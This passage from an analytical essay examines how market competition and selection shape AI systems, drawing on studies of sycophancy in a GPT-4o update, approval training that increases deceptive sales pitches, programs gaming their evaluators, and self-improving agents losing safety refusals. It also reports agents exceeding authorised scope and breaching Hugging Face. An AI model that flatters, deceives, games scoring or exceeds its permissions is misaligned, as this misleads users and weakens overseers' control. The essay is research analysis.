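A regulator wanting something between these two policies would need to know when an AI system had become capable of evolving. Rana and Singh argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to govern without measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that checks the whole agentic system for five properties.

| Property | What an assessor would look for |
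|---|---|
| Replication | The system can create new instances of itself autonomously |
| Heritable persistence | Prompts, memories, tools, code or policies carry over |
| Variation | The system changes through rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or making new tools |
| Selection pressure | Rewards, benchmarks, engagement, sales, survival or evasion favour some variants |
| Access to the environment | The system can use browsers, cloud services, robots or an institution's workflows |

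They cite Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills, memory and subagents during a single continuous run, as a sign of urgency. Variation and persistence occur in such an agent without a new release for a regulator to inspect.

Release decisions would depend on the assessment. Developers could not release agents that acquire cloud computing on their own or deploy themselves without supervision. Each agent variant would carry a signature that its developer could revoke, and would run in a restricted environment. An independent party would log its high-risk actions, and developers would test in advance whether it still accepted shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

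Some of the five properties are more informative than others. Almost every commercial agent faces selection through sales, and many have memory and a browser, so autonomous replication better distinguishes a potential feral population from an ordinary product. Rana and Singh also give no numerical cut-offs, so an assessor must decide how much persistence or variation is too much.

Their most useful proposal may be that developers of high-impact systems keep lineage records, which would give the history of each prompt, memory state, set of tools, model merge and deployment configuration. An analyst who also had each variant's number of successors and its score on a common test could calculate the selection and transmission terms of the Price equation for a real population of agents. A developer could then find out whether its agents were becoming less deferential because of its own changes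 or because customers kept copying the less deferential ones.

Records and revocable signatures work best where a developer or hosting company still controls the system. Someone who downloads open weights can remove the signature and keep no records, so regulators would know least about the AI populations that most resemble an ecosystem.

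## Selection acting on the designers' own choices

A developer can control every copy of its models and still have little freedom in deciding what those models should be like. Defenders of the evolutionary argument accept that designers choose, but reply that other people decide which choices pay. The reply has five steps:

1. Developers choose how to build, train and test their systems.
2. Users, customers and investors reward some of those choices more than others.
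3. Developers whose choices pay grow, and rivals copy them.
4. Developers whose choices do not pay shrink, change course or leave the field.
5. The choices that become common are the ones that pay, whether or not most developers would have preferred them.

In this process, firms and their ways of working spread or die out, and the models change with them. It doesn't require blind variation, many generations of models or a system that copies itself. It also doesn't determine in advance which traits succeed, so it leads to harm only where harmful traits attract customers or money.

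### From pointers to firms

In *Origin of Species*, Darwin illustrated unconscious selection with a man who keeps pointers. He was sure that if such owners bred only from their best dogs, the breed would change over the centuries. He also described two flocks of Leicester sheep, which Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess had bred from the same stock for more than fifty years without mixing in other sheep. The flocks came to look like different varieties, which neither owner could have expected or even wished for. Chance may have contributed, since small flocks drift apart even without selection. Darwin thought unconscious selection was slower than methodical selection but more efficient.

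These owners made every breeding decision themselves, and together their decisions produced a result nobody had chosen. But nothing forced them to choose as they did, so a man who preferred slow pointers could have gone on breeding them.

Firms have less freedom. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that companies cannot know in advance which action will earn the most, but that those that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their motives. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, everyone still moving is on that road, and an onlooker might think they chose it wisely, though none of them knew it had petrol.

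Alchian began with the extreme case in which businesspeople act at random, then added foresight, imitation and trial and error. He denied that he was dismissing purposeful behaviour. His argument is therefore compatible with skilled AI designers, whose foresight affects which designs they offer, while the market still determines which designs last.

Two features of Alchian's account weaken the reply. First, a company needs only positive profits to survive, not the highest possible profits, so a developer that earns enough can go on paying for safety work. Competition also rewards relative performance, so if a developer and its rivals are all equally careful, none of them loses its place by being careful. A developer that needs new capital every year faces a harsher test, because investors compare it with its rivals. Second, companies can survive by luck, so a company's long survival is weak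 evidence that its methods work. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to match coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter turned the idea into computer simulations of whole industries. Winter had criticised Alchian for not explaining how firms preserve and copy successful behaviour. He and Nelson proposed that they do so through routines, settled ways of doing things that can outlast the people who began them. In their most complex models, profitable firms expand and so spread their routines, while unprofitable firms shrink and search for better ones. Nelson and Winter saw this as a combination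 of Darwinian and Lamarckian evolution. If one counts firms, the expansion belongs in the selection term of the Price equation and the search in the transmission term.

Focusing on routines also partly answers Yudkowsky's point that corporations copy themselves poorly, because a firm that grows tenfold spreads its routines without producing any spin-offs.

### Firms that fail

Alchian described a survey in which every employer says that higher wages have not changed the way it uses labour. They could all be telling the truth and the industry could still come to use less labour, because firms that already used less have lower costs and are more likely to survive.

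The same could happen to safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five AI developers use 20% of their computing for safety testing and five equally large rivals use 5%. The average, weighted by size, is 12.5%. If the careful developers grow by 50% a year while their rivals double in size every year, the average falls to 9.5% after three years and 7.9% after five. No company has reduced its own share, and each could truthfully tell a regulator so. If the careful developers grew faster than their rivals, the average would rise.

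There is little sign so far that selection through company failure matters at the frontier. The three companies whose models have led Epoch's index since GPT-4 are all still in business. With so few firms, chance would also strongly influence which of them failed.

### Firms that imitate winners

Imitation is faster, because a practice can spread through an industry without anyone going bankrupt. Hendrycks cites companies that copied TikTok and pushed addictive short clips on their own users. He also cites Microsoft, which built its Edge browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome, the rival that had beaten Internet Explorer.

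Alchian explained that businesses copy what successful firms have in common because they seldom know which habits made those firms successful, and because following a convention spares them the blame for a bad decision of their own. A useless or harmful habit can therefore spread alongside the useful ones. He also noted that a clumsy imitator sometimes makes an improvement by accident, and others then copy it.

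What rivals copy depends on what they can see. A company can learn from a few hours of use that a competitor's assistant is warm and quick, but not how many versions the competitor refused to release. Companies are therefore likely to copy selling points more readily than restraint, unless their competitors publicise the restraint, as they sometimes do. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* that Sam Altman had pledged to match this at OpenAI.

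### Feedback that enters the next training run

Users can also change a model more directly when a developer trains it on their reactions. The best-documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

In the reinforcement learning that OpenAI uses after pre-training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the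 ratings had probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

A small calculation shows how adding a signal can reverse a preference that nobody meant to change. Suppose the total reward is

reward = company's own score + *b* × user approval

where *b* is the weight on approval. A candid answer scores 0.8 with the company and 0.5 with users, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer wins as long as *b* is below 0.5. Above that, training favours flattery, although the company's own scoring is the same as before.

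Users influenced the outcome a second time when OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of them in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups. They seemed to like it. Automated behaviour tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether a few subjective doubts justified holding back a popular update. It launched the update, and later called that "the wrong call".

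OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

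Hendrycks had warned in 2023 that when people reward a model for being right, they really reward it for saying what they already think is right, which could produce a "yes man". The episode supports this mechanism, but the evidence is thin because it concerns one update, the only detailed account is OpenAI's own, and the company published no figures for how much each change contributed.

The sycophancy episode is also evidence for the influence of deliberate design. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff reversed the change within days of recognising the problem, even though test users had liked the result. They acted quickly partly because the flattery was so blatant. A smaller increase might have passed the same tests and pleased the same users without being reversed.

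### Training for an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, examined what happens when training rewards only approval. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote competing messages. Twenty simulated people, all GPT-4o-mini playing different characters, commented on the messages and each picked one. El and Zou kept the message the majority preferred, discarded the other, and trained the model to write more like the winner. In a second method, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They trained on 1,024 examples for each task and tested on another 1,024.

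GPT-4o compared each message with its source to measure harm. In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material, while the model trained with text feedback described it as soft silicone, which was not in the product description. A post by another trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of the reported 78.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. The other columns show the percentage of messages with each fault before and after training.

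| Fault | Qwen: gain in approval | Qwen: messages with the fault | Llama: gain in approval | Llama: messages with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% | +5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Populism in elections | +3.0 | 26.69% → 29.87% | +4.9 | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation in elections | +3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% | +4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | +7.5 | 1.60% → 1.86% | +2.4 | 0.98% → 1.37% |
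| Disinformation on social media | +7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% | +2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Faults increased in nine of the ten comparisons, but by widely varying amounts. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, while Llama's misleading sales pitches rose by about three in every thousand.

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3-point gain, which used the simpler method, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. That gain is in the share of simulated customers who preferred the pitch, not in goods sold.

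Two results fit poorly with the idea that audiences were rewarding dishonesty. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. Under the simpler method, Qwen's sales pitches gained only 0.08 points in approval, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Some of the increase may therefore come from fine-tuning itself rather than the audience's preferences. El and Zou cannot separate the two causes because they compared trained models with untrained ones. Comparing them with a model trained on randomly picked messages would help, much like the condition without selection that Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*.

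The audience was simulated, but people also found the pitches more appealing. Human participants preferred the pitches of the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. The comparisons measured only whether the pitches were attractive. Real customers who can look up or return a product might punish invented details, and El and Zou suggest that training on real people's feedback could reduce the harm.

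The models were instructed to stay truthful, and training made them follow those instructions less closely. This is the experiment's closest example of selection defeating a designer's aim. But El and Zou deliberately gave truthfulness no weight when choosing the winning messages. A developer that discarded false messages before training would be selecting for something else. Some such filters exist. OpenAI's fine-tuning service blocked El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on election content, but they met no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

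### Defeated aims or profitable ones

A critic can accept all this evidence and still deny that an evolutionary process overrode the designers' choices. Boudry's comparison with tobacco companies suggests this argument: if OpenAI wanted people to enjoy ChatGPT, a model that people enjoyed met that goal, and the problem was the ordinary one of a business pursuing the wrong measure.

But a company has more than one aim. OpenAI wanted a model that users liked but that did not flatter them. In April 2025, the A/B test gave it figures on whether users liked the model, while the concern about flattery rested on a few testers' misgivings. Competition can strengthen the wishes that bring in users and leave a developer's other wishes without support, even if it doesn't override them. On this account, "designers aiming at profit" and "selection acting on designers" often describe the same event, and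 they differ only when a developer tries to act on an unprofitable aim.

How often that happens depends on what buyers want. In a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen replied to Hendrycks that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, so AIs will evolve to please us, at least for a while. Some buyers may want a ruthless assistant, but Cowen did not and doubted that everyone else did. He also complained that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions from verbal argument, even though biology and economics are full of formal models, and asked for a model that included human choices.

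Two years later, the GPT-4o update revealed a gap in Cowen's first point. The model did evolve to please people, which was the problem. His argument works for traits that users still like once they know the consequences.

Cowen's second suggestion was to treat an AI as economists treat an employee whose effort the employer cannot observe. If the employee does not mind risk, the employer can let them bear the gains and losses from the work, which gives them every reason to do it well. Cowen thought people might get the best possible result from AIs in the same way, and that people would stop investing in AIs that did no useful work. But an AI system with no property cannot bear a loss, and a payment motivates it only if it values the payment. In practice the contract would have to be with the company that sells the system, so the outcome would again depend on what is profitable for the company.

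That company can illustrate a very simple version of the model Cowen wanted. Suppose a deceptive sales agent earns its owner an extra $5 per customer, and each customer who discovers the deception costs the owner $200 in refunds, fines and lost business. Deception pays if fewer than one customer in 40 finds out. The owner doesn't need to calculate this. By Alchian's argument, firms that happen to make the more profitable choice will grow, and others will copy them.

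On this model, buyers and regulators can be expected to reward reliable systems where deception is easy to detect. Someone who orders a silicone watch case can check the sales pitch within a minute of opening the parcel, whereas a voter misled by a campaign statement may never find out. Regulators can increase the penalty for being caught, and El and Zou note that American law already forbids deceptive sales practices, but a fine has little effect if hardly anyone detects the offence. Hendrycks concedes that there are economic incentives to make models safer, but thinks the desire for performance outweighs them. His evidence is the move from chess programs that people could inspect to neural networks that they could not. That shows buyers giving up transparency for performance, but not that they would give up reliability, which is part of performance for most uses.

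### Two decisions in 2026

Frontier developers made several decisions in 2026 that put safety limits and competition in direct conflict. Two of them point in opposite directions.

A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the evolutionary reply predicts. A developer known for caution changed its own rule to depend on its position relative to rivals, which also decides survival in Alchian's account.

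In September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within the scope people had authorised. OpenAI held it back despite fierce competition, much as a breeder rejects a disobedient animal, which is what Boudry and Friederich would expect.

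Both decisions are more ambiguous than they look. Anthropic changed a promise about the future, which does not show that it has ever released a model it would otherwise have held back. Six months later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. A careful developer may also have a safety reason to drop a promise to pause, because if it stops while less careful rivals continue, the average system in use becomes less safe, as in the example of the ten developers.

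OpenAI's restraint was probably less costly than it seems, and by September holding the model back may have been good business. The company had begun to release GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so it already had a leading model to sell. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product for most customers. And OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a senator had opened an investigation into the breach.

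The Anthropic case is somewhat more informative, because the company tied its willingness to pause to what competitors do. The OpenAI case shows that a developer can still reject a finished model when the fault is visible and the public is watching. It would have been more informative if customers had liked the fault.

### Observations that would separate the readings

A harmful trait may be common among AI systems because developers have not noticed it, because they want the money it brings, or because they oppose it but fear losing customers. Each explanation predicts different behaviour from developers.

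| Why the trait is common | What developers do once they can measure it | What they do once a rule binds all their rivals |
|---|---|---|
| They had not noticed it | Remove it, even if rivals keep it | Nothing more, since it has gone |
| They want the profit | Keep it | Resist the rule or look for ways round it |
| They oppose it but fear losing customers | Keep it, or remove it and lose ground | Remove it willingly |

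The flattery in GPT-4o fits the top row, since OpenAI removed it without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic's revised policy looks more like the bottom row, as does *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress. But such statements are weak evidence, because a company may call for a common rule to look good or because the rule would burden smaller rivals more. Its behavior after the rule takes effect is a better test.

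The most telling observation would be a trait that spreads even though every developer works against it. This can happen even if each developer succeeds in reducing the trait in its own models. In the worked example of deferential and independent agents, average deference fell even when designers raised it by 0.05 in every successor, because the independent agents had more successors. Similarly, if two companies each made their assistant slightly less flattering but users moved to the more flattering one, the average user could encounter more flattery than before.

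Each company could publish an honest report of its progress against flattery, and neither report would reveal the increase.

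## Selection among many cheap agent variants

The other main reply to the objection from design is about agents rather than firms. Its defenders accept that base models have had few generations, but they expect agents to have many more, because a customer can change a prompt or copy a fine-tuned version in minutes.

### Copies and variants

Selection requires variation among agents, which a large number of agents does not guarantee. Suppose that a company runs a million copies of one agent, all with the same model, prompt and tools. Some copies will do better because they happen to get easier customers, but whichever copies the company duplicates, the next million will be the same as the last. The covariance in the Price equation is zero because the trait does not vary. Now suppose that 1,000 customers each edit the prompt. If the edits affect how well the agents do and people copy the successful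 prompts, all of Lewontin's conditions hold, even though there are far fewer variants than there were copies.

Two copies of an agent with a memory will differ after a week of serving different customers, because each records what happens to it. These differences are heritable if the company duplicates the memory when it copies an agent, but not if every new copy starts with a blank memory. A company can therefore limit how much selection acts on its agents without reducing their number.

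### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues tested whether selection among prompts could change agents' behaviour. They ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each round, every agent received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and submitted an answer.

Each agent began with 1,000 units of an invented currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents lost 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they lost nothing for wrong answers but paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent broke even in the first market if it was right 80% of the time, and in the second if it used 100 tokens per answer. The starting agents were right 37% of the time and used about 310 tokens per answer, so on average they lost a little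 over 200 units a round in either market.

When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program removed it. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that agent's prompt. The rewriting instructions asked for variation but did not mention the market, so the variation was blind in Campbell's sense. Because the agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, none could plan how to avoid removal.

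A neutral condition had no payments, and each round the program replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten versions of randomly chosen prompts. This shows what rewriting does without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Agents replaced per round | Population turnovers in 25 rounds |
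|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| Tokens charged | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.99 | 2.5 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 2 | 2.5 |

The last column is the replacement rate multiplied by 25 rounds and divided by 20 agents. Where errors were heavily penalized, 18.5 replacements, less than one full turnover of the population, were enough to raise accuracy to 94%. Where token use was heavily penalized, accuracy fell to 10% in about two and a half turnovers. These turnover figures are averages, since some founders survived to the end while other places were refilled several times.

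Selection could work this fast because it was severe. Most of the starting agents were heading for bankruptcy, and every replacement descended from one of the top five. The populations also varied from the start, because each founder had a different rewrite of the same prompt. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder. That never happened in the neutral condition, where an average of 6.7 founding lineages survived.

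In the neutral condition, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points, which was not statistically significant after a correction for the 12 tests that Pilgrim and colleagues ran. But ten runs could easily miss a real effect, and they do not rule out that rewriting tends to make prompts longer and more careful. In the Price equation, this tendency would belong to the transmission term. It may have contributed to the rise in accuracy in the market that fined errors, although prompts there were rewritten fewer than half as many times. Where tokens were costly, it would have opposed selection, and selection was clearly stronger. Final accuracy in both markets differed significantly from the neutral condition, but answer length in the market that fined errors did not, so selection may not have caused the longer answers there.

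### A trait that nobody priced

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, even though that market had no rule about accuracy. Sonnet solves long multiplications more reliably when it writes out the intermediate steps, and an agent that writes less has fewer steps to work from. Across the 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. The prompts that spread instructed agents to show no working, and one began "You are a silent calculator". As such prompts became common, both token use and accuracy fell.

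Agents that used fewer tokens had more successors and were also less accurate, so the covariance between fitness and accuracy was negative even though nobody had chosen agents for being wrong. This is a correlated response, like the floppy ears that may have come with tameness in Belyaev's foxes.

The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so it came from the model rather than the market. As a precaution, a developer could try many prompts before releasing an agent, without selecting among them, and see which traits rise and fall together. Any valuable trait that falls as cost falls is at risk once customers choose on price.

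Careless agents would still have had the advantage at these prices if customers had refused to pay for wrong sums, as real customters might. In the final averages for the two markets, the careful agent was right 94% of the time and used 443 tokens, while the careless one was right 10% of the time and used 160. The careful agent would do better only if customers paid more than about 337 units for each correct answer (283 extra tokens divided by 0.84 extra correct answers). At 100 units, it would go bankrupt sooner than the careless agent.

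Pilgrim and colleagues say that their useless but inexpensive agents resemble the selfish ones Hendrycks describes. They acknowledge that the tasks and market rules were unrealistic, that they tuned some settings in a pilot, and that they tried only one model. People wrote the payment rules, so Boudry could fairly call the experiment breeding. On that view, the breeders controlled every copy and got the inexpensive agents they paid for, but they also lost accuracy, which they had not asked for.

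Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a game of giving over ten generations, and the top half survived each time. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that bias in how new agents wrote their strategies caused the changes, but the contrast is still a reason not to generalise from one base model.

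### Agents that rewrite their own code

Variation need not be blind for selection to act on it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, had coding agents design their own successors in a repeated cycle:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers are more likely to become parents, as are agents with few children, but every agent has some chance.
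2. The parent studies the records of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the new agent on coding tasks and archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

Zhang and colleagues began with one simple agent and ran 80 iterations. On SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix bugs in real software, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying model's weights never changed. The agents improved by giving themselves better tools, such as one for editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and by attempting a task several times and having a model choose the best attempt.

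A parent agent that studies its failures and writes a remedy produces directed variation, which belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, while the choice of parents belongs to the selection term. Zhang and colleagues also tested what each part of the procedure contributed. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon tapered off. When the program kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, one poor modification held back everything after it. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, so some useful lineages looked like failures at first.

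As Boudry notes, people set the benchmarks. They also fixed the rule for choosing parents, which the agents could not alter. The process was not especially quick, either. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per new agent, because each agent had to attempt dozens of tasks before the program could compare it with others.

Later systems have changed what counts as a round. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that *Live-SWE-Agent* revises its own tools while working on a task. The survey also describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive whole branches of the family tree are.

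Selection on one ability can improve another. The agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the starting agent, though it had never seen them. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in their agents, but they warned that selection could also increase misalignment over successive generations if a benchmark leaves out safety.

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, applies a similar method to programs that solve mathematical and engineering problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop in which a language model modifies promising programs, an evaluator scores the results, and some of the better programs become parents of the next batch. The user typically supplies the evaluator. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), which used an open-source imitation of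 AlphaEvolve, notes that the model's weights do not change during this process.

The programs cannot modify the evaluator, so the user has about as much control over which ones are copied as a breeder could want. Even so, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that some programs raised their scores without getting better at the task, for instance by returning an unexpected type of value that the evaluator scored wrongly. Testing more variants makes this more likely. If one candidate in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring, a developer who tries ten candidates has a 0.1% chance of encountering one that does. With 10,000 candidates the chance is 63%, and the search then selects that candidate and makes new variants from it.

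### Descent among open models

In these experiments the researchers knew the parent of every agent. Ordinary users seldom keep such records, but Hugging Face, which hosts the largest public collection of AI models, lets developers name the model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used this information to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. It compared the models' metadata, such as licence, languages and intended task, where a biologist would compare DNA.

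Reproduction among models is very uneven. IBM's granite-3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 direct offspring had offspring of their own. Models in the same family also resembled each other much more than randomly chosen models did. Two of Lewontin's conditions, inheritance and unequal propagation, therefore seem to hold.

Laufer and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from the same parent were more like each other than like the parent. If each model changed at random, two siblings would differ by both sets of changes, so each should be closer to the parent than to the other. The finding means that developers working separately tend to change the same parent in the same direction.

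Licences show how strong this tendency can be. In about 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the child had a different licence from its parent, and 84% of these changes followed a consistent order, mostly from restrictive to permissive. The licence for Google's Gemma models restricts sexually explicit uses and requires people to pass on its terms. When developers changed it, they most often chose one of two licences without such restrictions, sometimes apparently in breach of the original terms. The average child's description was also about half as long as its parent's.

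Nobody coordinated these changes, so they support Müller and colleagues' doubts about centralised control, but they are weaker evidence of selection. Laufer and colleagues measured the transmission term by comparing parents with children. Measuring the selection term would require checking whether models with permissive licences have more offspring than other models, which the same family trees would make possible. Metadata are also a poor substitute for behaviour. A model that loses a clause from its licence may answer every question exactly as its parent did, and software automatically generates some of the shorter descriptions.

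Fine-tuning also has limits. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used the same data to study how open language models came to handle images. Of 22,928 recorded fine-tunings of text models, only 50 produced a model that handled both images and text. About 60% of the models with this ability had no recorded parent. Once such a model existed, people fine-tuned it heavily, and three parents accounted for almost half of the recorded fine-tunings from one image-and-text model to another.

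Some of these apparent founders may contain an older text model that nobody recorded, so they may not be entirely new. But the pattern suggests that cheap variants mostly adjust what a base model can already do, while larger additions need new data and new components. This limits how far agents could evolve between one base model and the next, but it does little to prevent them from losing restraints, such as refusing to write malicious code.

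### Agents that change while they work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents lose such restraints when they try to improve themselves. They call self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways "misevolution". One of their agents, built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through three rounds of software tasks and saved the strategies it had learned. It refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before the tasks but only 54.4% when given its saved strategies, although the model itself had not changed.

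Another experiment used AFlow, a program that tries different ways of combining a model's answers and keeps those that do best on coding problems. After 20 iterations, refusals had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning arrangement, which looked harmless, generated three answers and then picked one. The picking step favoured detailed answers, which are the dangerous ones when someone asks for malicious software.

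Only the AFlow experiment clearly involves selection among variants. AFlow selected for coding performance, and willingness to refuse fell as a correlated response. The agent with saved strategies had no competing variants or successors. Some of its change may have come from having a long text about coding in its context, regardless of the strategies the text recommended.

A change within one agent can still provide variation for selection. Shao and colleagues followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. It behaved safely until about round 60, by which time it had granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its behaviour abruptly became less safe. If a company copied its highest-rated agent along with that agent's memory, thousands of copies could inherit this habit, even if their own customers had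 never asked for a refund.

Simple corrections helped, but unevenly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to AFlow's selection step raised the rate from 5.6% to 13.1%. When Shao and colleagues asked agents to turn outside software containing hidden malicious code into tools, telling them to check the software's safety beforehand raised one model's refusal rate from 7.28% to 69.0%. None of these measures fully solved the problem, but all were added after the fact, and AFlow's original criteria had not included safety. Discarding every arrangement that refuses less often than its parent would be a more direct test of whether selection can preserve both performance and safety.

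### What survives a new base model

If selection has shaped thousands of agents and the developer then replaces the base model they share, whether each change remains depends on where it is stored.

| Where the change is stored | What happens when the base model changes |
|---|---|
| Prompt, tools or surrounding code | Users can move it to the new model, where it may have different effects |
| Memory | The same, if users copy it across |
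| Fine-tuned weights | It disappears unless someone repeats the fine-tuning |
| Text the agent has written | It can shape the new model if developers train on it |

Zhang and colleagues found that changes to the code around a model can carry over very well to a different model. They took the best agent from the SWE-bench run, which had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and swapped in other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent on the same model. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the improvement was much smaller, from 23.0% to 33.0%.

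A prompt's side effects can disappear when developers keep the prompt but replace the base model. The silent calculators were inaccurate because Sonnet 4.6 needed to write out its working. On a future model that could multiply five-digit numbers without writing out its working, the same prompt might be both cheap and accurate. Replacing a base model may therefore create new links between traits as well as break old ones.

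Training data is the least direct way for a habit to spread. If agents with some habit write a large share of the next model's training text, the habit can return even after people have deleted all of those agents. DeepSeek-V3's tendency to call itself ChatGPT may be an example, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the clearest account.

In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. The company later traced much of the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all answers but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so they mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other answers did. OpenAI had meant to reward playful language, but its reward signal favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins, so these mentions increased as a correlated response.

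During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by almost the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt as in answers with it. OpenAI thinks developers can then reinforce such a habit by reusing model-written answers as training examples, and a search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of these creatures. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did. If The Next Web is right that GPT-5.5 had a fully retrained base, the habit outlasted both the personality that produced it and the model in which it began.

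This is good evidence that a trait can pass from one base model to the next, but it does not establish how the trait passed. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward signal may have acted on the new model directly as well as through earlier models' answers. Training one copy of the model with the goblin examples and another without them would separate these two effects. Customer choice did not spread the habit. The case does show that a cheap variant used for one answer in 40 can affect a much more expensive successor.

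It also shows that developers can block the route once they notice it. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 was too far along for these changes, so OpenAI added an instruction for its coding version not to mention goblins.

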